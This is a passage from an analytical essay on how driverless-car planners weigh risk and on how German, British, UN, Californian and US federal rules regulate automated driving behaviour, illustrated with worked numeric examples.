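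The Munich formula can give the opposite answer. Suppose a cyclist runs a red light, and braking would leave them with a risk of 0.30. Swerving would reduce that to 0.05 but expose an oncoming driver to a risk of 0.10. Swerving halves the total risk, from 0.30 to 0.15, so a planner that minimises the total would swerve. If the planner discounts the cyclist's risk because they broke the law, braking gives the lower total only when the discount exceeds 60%.

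Many people would probably agree with Gerdes here. His approach also needs less information, because the car doesn't have to compare injuries. But nearly every manoeuvre puts somebody at slight risk, so engineers still need numbers to define when a car has broken its duty. Gerdes accepts this and compares the result to RSS, with set margins around the car.

If two plans both give the cyclist a legal amount of room, the duty of care may not determine which is better. It is also unclear what the car should do when a tree falls across the road and nobody has broken a duty. Combining the approaches might work better than using either alone. Firm limits on endangering bystanders would rule out some plans, and a risk formula would be used to choose among the rest.

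### Roff and the objective function

Roff thinks the trolley problem distracts people from the ethical decisions engineers make about ordinary driving. A trolley case involves one decision with known results, whereas a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions with incomplete information, each affecting what it can do next. The values that matter most are therefore in the objective function, the formula that defines the car's goals. For example, someone has to decide how to weigh comfort against energy use, and that decision affects every journey.

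The Munich planner supports her argument. Suppose a third plan, C, keeps the car behind the cyclist, with a risk of 0.001 to each person. If the planner scores only the average risk and the difference in risk, each with a weight of 1, plan C scores 0.001 and plan B scores 0.0105. If it then adds more than 0.0095 to plan C's score for the delay, the car will overtake. The weight given to a few seconds of the passenger's time may therefore matter more to the cyclist than any choice between total risk and equality.

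Patrick Lin, a philosopher whose view Roff discusses, replies that trolley cases isolate useful questions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting someone die. He adds that programmers, unlike drivers in an emergency, have time to think about the answers. This is a fair defence. Trolley cases can help people decide which terms belong in an objective function, though they help little in deciding how much weight to give a delay.

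Roff also wants engineers to consider effects beyond a single drive. For example, cars that deliver groceries might mostly serve wealthy districts and leave people in poorer ones with no better access to fresh food. A planner that scores the next few seconds of driving cannot address that, however carefully people choose its weights.

### Reed and goals set by government

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) doubt both complete lists of rules and learning from examples. They argue that roads are too varied for anyone to write a rule for every situation, and that strictly obeying traffic law is sometimes less safe than breaking it. They consider when a car should be allowed to exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. A human driver can use discretion in such cases, but a car needs some way to compare the risk of obeying with the risk of disobeying.

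They give three reasons why examples alone won't provide one. Dangerous situations are rare, so no data set can cover them all. A car that copies behaviour doesn't learn the principles behind it, so it can't apply them to new situations. It also can't justify its actions after a crash, which matters if a court has to decide who was at fault.

Simulation eases the first problem but doesn't remove it. Advocates of learned driving would dispute the second, since networks can handle some unfamiliar situations, but that doesn't show they learned the right principle. The third claim needs updating because some newer models generate verbal explanations of their driving, though these don't always match what the car does.

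Reed and colleagues propose that governments define "ethical goal functions" with input from the public. Manufacturers would optimise their cars' behaviour for these goals, and each region could set and revise its own. Ordinary traffic rules would still apply, and the goal function would resolve cases that the rules handle badly. The Munich formula is an example of what such a function might look like.

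Cars that break rules whenever a calculation favours it could be hard for other people to predict. Reed and colleagues recognise that predictability matters, and cite a finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, possibly because of where and when they stopped at junctions.

A shared goal also wouldn't ensure that different cars behave alike. Suppose a government requires planners to protect whoever faces the greatest risk. With the estimates in the earlier example, a car would choose plan B. A second company's software might estimate the cyclist's chance of a collision to be half as high, which would put the cyclist's risk at 0.008 under plan A and 0.005 under plan B. The highest risk would then be the passenger's 0.009 under plan B, so that company's car would choose plan A and drive closer to the cyclist. The government would have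 to test the companies' risk estimates as well as set the goal.

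## What the law requires of automated driving behaviour

Some laws on automated driving state a rule about behaviour, such as stopping at a stop line. Others set a standard of care, such as driving as well as a careful person would, or require a company to produce evidence that its car is safe before the car carries anyone. No country appears to have given manufacturers an ethical goal function like the one Reed and colleagues proposed. A learned model could satisfy all of these existing requirements, but some are harder to prove than others. Engineers can count how often a model stops at stop lines, but it is less obvious what they should count to show that it drives carefully.

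### Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics

In 2017 an Ethics Commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. Several of them concern accidents that the car can no longer avoid:

- Protecting people comes before protecting animals or property.
- The software must not distinguish between people by features such as age, sex or physical condition.
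- It must not offset victims against one another, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating a risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission also thought that nobody could settle in advance a real choice between one life and another. Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's report, which was influenced by the trolley problem, paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

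That Act included only part of the commission's list. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weight them further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). The section leaves out the commission's rules on numbers and on uninvolved people, so it doesn't settle whether a car may hit one person to spare two, or swerve towards a bystander to save a cyclist who ran a red light. Kirchmair calls this the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The Munich planner and Gerdes' duty of care can lead to different decisions about the cyclist, and section 1e seems to allow both.

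Section 1e is more definite about ordinary traffic law, which the car must be able to obey unaided. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state, usually by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. At the stopped van, the car would have to wait for permission before crossing the solid line. Elluswamy wants a network to make such judgments, but German law requires a person to make them. That person can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote agent was about the school bus in Austin.

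### How an approval body could test the ban

When a planner has a written cost function, an approval body can start by reading the formula. The Munich planner has no term for age or sex, but its harm estimate depends on mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary pedestrian at 10 m/s, an 80 kg adult's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and a 30 kg child's by 9.8 m/s, so the planner would score the child's harm slightly higher. Someone has to decide whether that difference is physics or a weighting by physical condition. Engineers could remove it by assigning every pedestrian the same mass.

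An end-to-end model has no such formula to read, so the approval body would have to test its behaviour. It could simulate scenes in which the car must hit one of two people, one young and one old, then rerun each scene with the two swapped. A model that ignores age should usually steer to the same side both times. Suppose the swap changes the car's direction in 60 of 1,000 scenes, so that the car hits the same person in both runs. If age made no difference, about 30 of those people would be old and 30 young. A split of 45 to 15 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so it would be good evidence that the model responds to age or to something correlated with it.

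The test has several weaknesses. Children are shorter than adults, so the model might respond to height rather than age, or detect the adult sooner. Recordings of human driving contain very few unavoidable crashes, so the model's choices in such scenes may be close to arbitrary and may change with the next version. A model that passes the test for age might still respond to sex or disability, so each would need its own scenes.

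The approval body can't just require the model to ignore age. A careful driver slows down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult, because the child is more likely to run out. Section 1e bans weighting people by age only when the danger is unavoidable, so a lawful model might have to use age in ordinary driving and ignore it in the last second before a crash. Nobody has a reliable way to train a single network to separate the two cases.

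The ban applies to systems that "provide for" a weighting, which most clearly means one an engineer has written. A manufacturer could argue that the ban does not cover a preference the network picked up by accident. Reading the ban to cover effects as well as intentions would protect people better, but approval would then depend on tests like the one above.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

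The UK has chosen a standard of care in its Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as travelling with an "acceptably low risk" of committing traffic infractions, but does not set a numerical limit. This standard suits learned models because engineers can measure a low risk even when they can't guarantee that the car will never break the law.

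The safety benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as an existing legal benchmark for judging human driving. A Statement of Safety Principles will explain how the government applies it. The Department for Transport published the draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. As of early December, the principles still appear to be in draft, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

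The draft's ten principles include following traffic law and the Highway Code, dealing with hazards early, behaving predictably, and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. Two of them conflict at the stopped van, where the principle on road markings favours staying in the lane and the principle on vulnerable road users favours giving the cyclist more room. The draft doesn't rank the principles, so in Censi and colleagues' terms it is a rulebook that leaves an important pair unranked.

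The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that British trials would be too small to produce statistically significant results and that collision figures would arrive too late to help with authorisation. Simple arithmetic supports the first point. If 50 cars each drove 20,000 miles in a year without a serious crash, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that their serious crash rate was below one per 333,000 miles.

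The draft relies on observable behaviour instead. Britain's driving test agency has helped adapt its examiners' framework to cover automated vehicles, at first for pilot schemes. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles three roundabouts well will probably handle the fourth. A learned model may not generalise in the same way. The retrained PlanT-2 in TrafficSignBench, for example, rarely broke a rule overall but did much worse at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts. An examiner who chose a route with few of either would overrate the model. Examiners therefore have to test a learned model in many more situations than they would a person, and select those situations deliberately.

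The tenth principle bears on imitation learning. Under it, human driving data used to judge whether a vehicle is safe should come from drivers in comparable places who are unimpaired, attentive and "follow traffic rules". Read narrowly, this covers the evidence for authorisation and not the training data. But it would still undermine a company's defence that its model drives like ordinary people, because most of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' study broke at least one motorway rule. A model that matched drivers who roll through stop signs would not count as careful and competent.

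The Department for Transport left explainability out of the principles and thinks other parts of the framework can deal with it better. A learned model could therefore satisfy the principles without generating an explanation of its driving. The loss is limited, because the explanations that driving models generate don't always match what the models do.

### The United Nations regulation and its safety case

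On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules on automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. The UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own procedures (Inside Global Tech, 2026, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*). Both cover systems that do all the driving, at least in some conditions, but not driver assistance that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's FSD.

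Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date at about a month after adoption, while Britain's transport department expected early 2027. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation (European Commission, 2025), so the binding text can't take effect before late December 2026. The one-month estimate may refer to the template.

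The texts require the system to comply with traffic law and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They don't specify which traffic rules to encode or how to encode them. Instead, the manufacturer has to write a safety case, which consists of claims about the system, arguments for those claims, and evidence.

A company might claim that its car fails to stop fully at a stop sign less than once in 1,000 approaches. If the planner code is hand-written, the company could submit the code that sets the planned speed beyond the line to zero, along with tests of how often perception detects the sign. A company with an end-to-end model could submit results from 3,000 typical approaches without a failure. Both kinds of evidence could be acceptable, but software updates affect them differently. The evidence for the written rule remains valid after an update to another part of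 the software, as long as the planner's code and the perception it relies on haven't changed, while the 3,000 approaches are evidence only for the version of the network that was tested.

The forum chose this flexibility deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the texts rely more on the safety case, company procedures and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The central standard, that of a competent and careful driver, is also partly left to manufacturers. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks them to explain how they apply it and does not presume that any one approach is better.

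A safety case lets a learned system qualify without having its behaviour written as a list of rules. It also gives the company a lot of influence over the test it has to pass, because the company writes the claims. A claim that the car "responds appropriately to school buses" would be much easier to support than a numerical one. Countries that apply the binding regulation recognise each other's approvals, so one authority that accepts vague claims could open several markets. Mobileye's parameters, or the list of assumptions in IEEE 2846, would at least give an assessor something specific to dispute.

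The regulation also requires cars to record safety-relevant data and manufacturers to report serious events. These requirements matter more for learned systems, because their faults may first become visible on the road. The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, called the two texts a beginning and not "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The drafting group plans further amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

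### California's notices to manufacturers

A ticket for a moving violation normally goes to the driver, but a driverless car doesn't have one. In California, since 1 July 2026, an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation can instead issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can leave the notice in the car, hand it to a company representative or send it by post.

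The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as potentially dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The DMV told reporters that it will investigate each notice and decide what the company must fix, and that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that can't (The Washington Times, 2026).

There seems to be no published count of these notices yet. The figure of about 8,300 Waymo tickets that circulated in September refers instead to San Francisco parking tickets issued between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). They cost Waymo $957,008, or about $115 each. The monthly number rose by roughly 80% from 2025 to 2026. Fleet growth may explain the rise, but the fines evidently didn't stop the illegal parking.

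The notices are part of a larger set of rules that California approved in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a structured safety case among the conditions for a permit, along with 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars. That distance alone proves little, because a car that completed it without a crash could still average one every 17,000 miles. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions. Its November freeway order against Waymo was one such restriction.

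One of the April rules comes close to prescribing software. Local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic "do not enter" zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A network that turns camera images into steering can't tell from those images that a fire chief has just closed four blocks, so the company needs some written constraint on the route, regardless of what system drives the car. Under a separate law, local authorities will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 from 2028 if its car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

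### Federal rules in the United States

States decide who may drive on their roads, while the federal government regulates the vehicle. This division made sense when the driver was a person, but it doesn't make clear who regulates driving software. Federal safety standards still cover equipment far more than behaviour. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in cars that no human will ever drive. Those cars would still have to stop within the same distance as others. But the standard doesn't address whether a car brakes "appropriately given a specific driving scenario", which the agency treats as a separate question, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

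NHTSA has no standard that addresses automated driving behaviour. It withdrew a Biden administration proposal for a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles, after companies indicated that few would join and safety groups objected that a voluntary scheme wasn't enough. The United States supported the UN's template, but NHTSA would have to go through its own rulemaking before the template could become American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can also decline to adopt the text if it gives its reasons. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill still pending at the end of June, would direct NHTSA to write regulations specific to automated driving.

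In the meantime, NHTSA controls driving behaviour mainly through its power over safety defects, as in its investigations of Tesla and Waymo. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, which runs automated cars in Texas, after a series of crashes. According to Covington, the agency questioned the system's "competence" at changing lanes, responding to vehicles ahead and dealing with objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA is in effect applying an unwritten standard of care after crashes have happened. A company can't easily show in advance that it meets such a standard, whether its planner is learned or hand-written.

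### Answering for a violation and dictating the software

If a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus in California, an officer can send the company a notice without knowing whether the perception system missed the stop arm, a written priority was wrong or a network had copied impatient drivers. This is outcome-based regulation, which treats learned and hand-written planners alike. Design-based regulation would specify what the company must build, such as a separate module that rejects any plan to pass a bus once the car has detected its stop arm.

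Holding the company accountable for violations lets the people who know the software best decide how to prevent them. But this works only if someone notices the violation and the consequences outweigh the cost of fixing the cause. A company can easily treat $115 parking fines as a business expense, but not the loss of access to every freeway in California. The regulator also has to count violations, not just injuries, because most illegal passes of a school bus hurt nobody.

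A duty to submit a safety case falls between the two approaches, because the regulator asks how the software works and why the company trusts it but does not prescribe the answers. Section 1e regulates the design more directly, by forbidding a kind of reasoning that might never affect a measurable outcome. For example, a car built to value older people less could have the same crash record as one that was not.

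Delegates to the UN's working group on automated vehicles had argued years earlier about how to regulate AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Russia's expert proposed treating AI as software, and therefore as a design feature for which regulators should set no design requirements. He also said that the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify. These two points are in tension, because regulators who can't verify what a system does have more reason to care about how it is built. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) record that France's expert took a different view in 2022, stressing transparency and the ability to check that such systems work properly.

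### Should the law require a layer of explicit rules?

A government could require every driverless car to have an output check containing certain traffic rules. This would mainly let inspectors read the rules and test them separately from the rest of the software. If a state changed its school bus law, each company could change the check without retraining its network, then show the regulator the new line. TrafficSignBench gives the idea some support, since planners performed much better when given written sign rules.

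Such a check would prevent only some violations. Suppose a car illegally passes ten of every 1,000 buses it meets, and it had detected the stop arm in seven of those ten cases. A working check would prevent those seven. The legal requirement would not prevent the other three, because the car would need better perception to detect the stop arm.

Waymo's experience is a more awkward problem for the proposal. The company describes a separate safety check that covers traffic law, yet its cars passed school buses, partly because one requirement overrode another. A law that only required a rule layer might have classed those cars as compliant. A stricter law would have to specify which rules the layer contains, how they rank and what information they use. Legislators would then have to write the rules, which nuTonomy estimated at 200 for one jurisdiction.

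Design requirements also become outdated. NHTSA complained in the Federal Register (2026) that many of its standards describe tests and hardware suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, and that some of these requirements now hinder newer designs. A mandatory software layer might become just as outdated if someone found a way to prove properties of neural networks directly. It could also let a company excuse a crash by pointing out that the car had followed every rule the government prescribed.

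These objections are persuasive against a general mandate but weaker against one limited to a few situations. Red lights, level crossings, stopped school buses and closed emergency zones have clear triggers and few exceptions, and mistakes in them can kill people. A regulator could require companies to report separate figures for how often the car fails to detect these situations and how often it detects them but responds wrongly. A company with an explicit check could bring the second figure close to zero and prove most of that from the code, while a company without one would have to test every release to demonstrate the same result.
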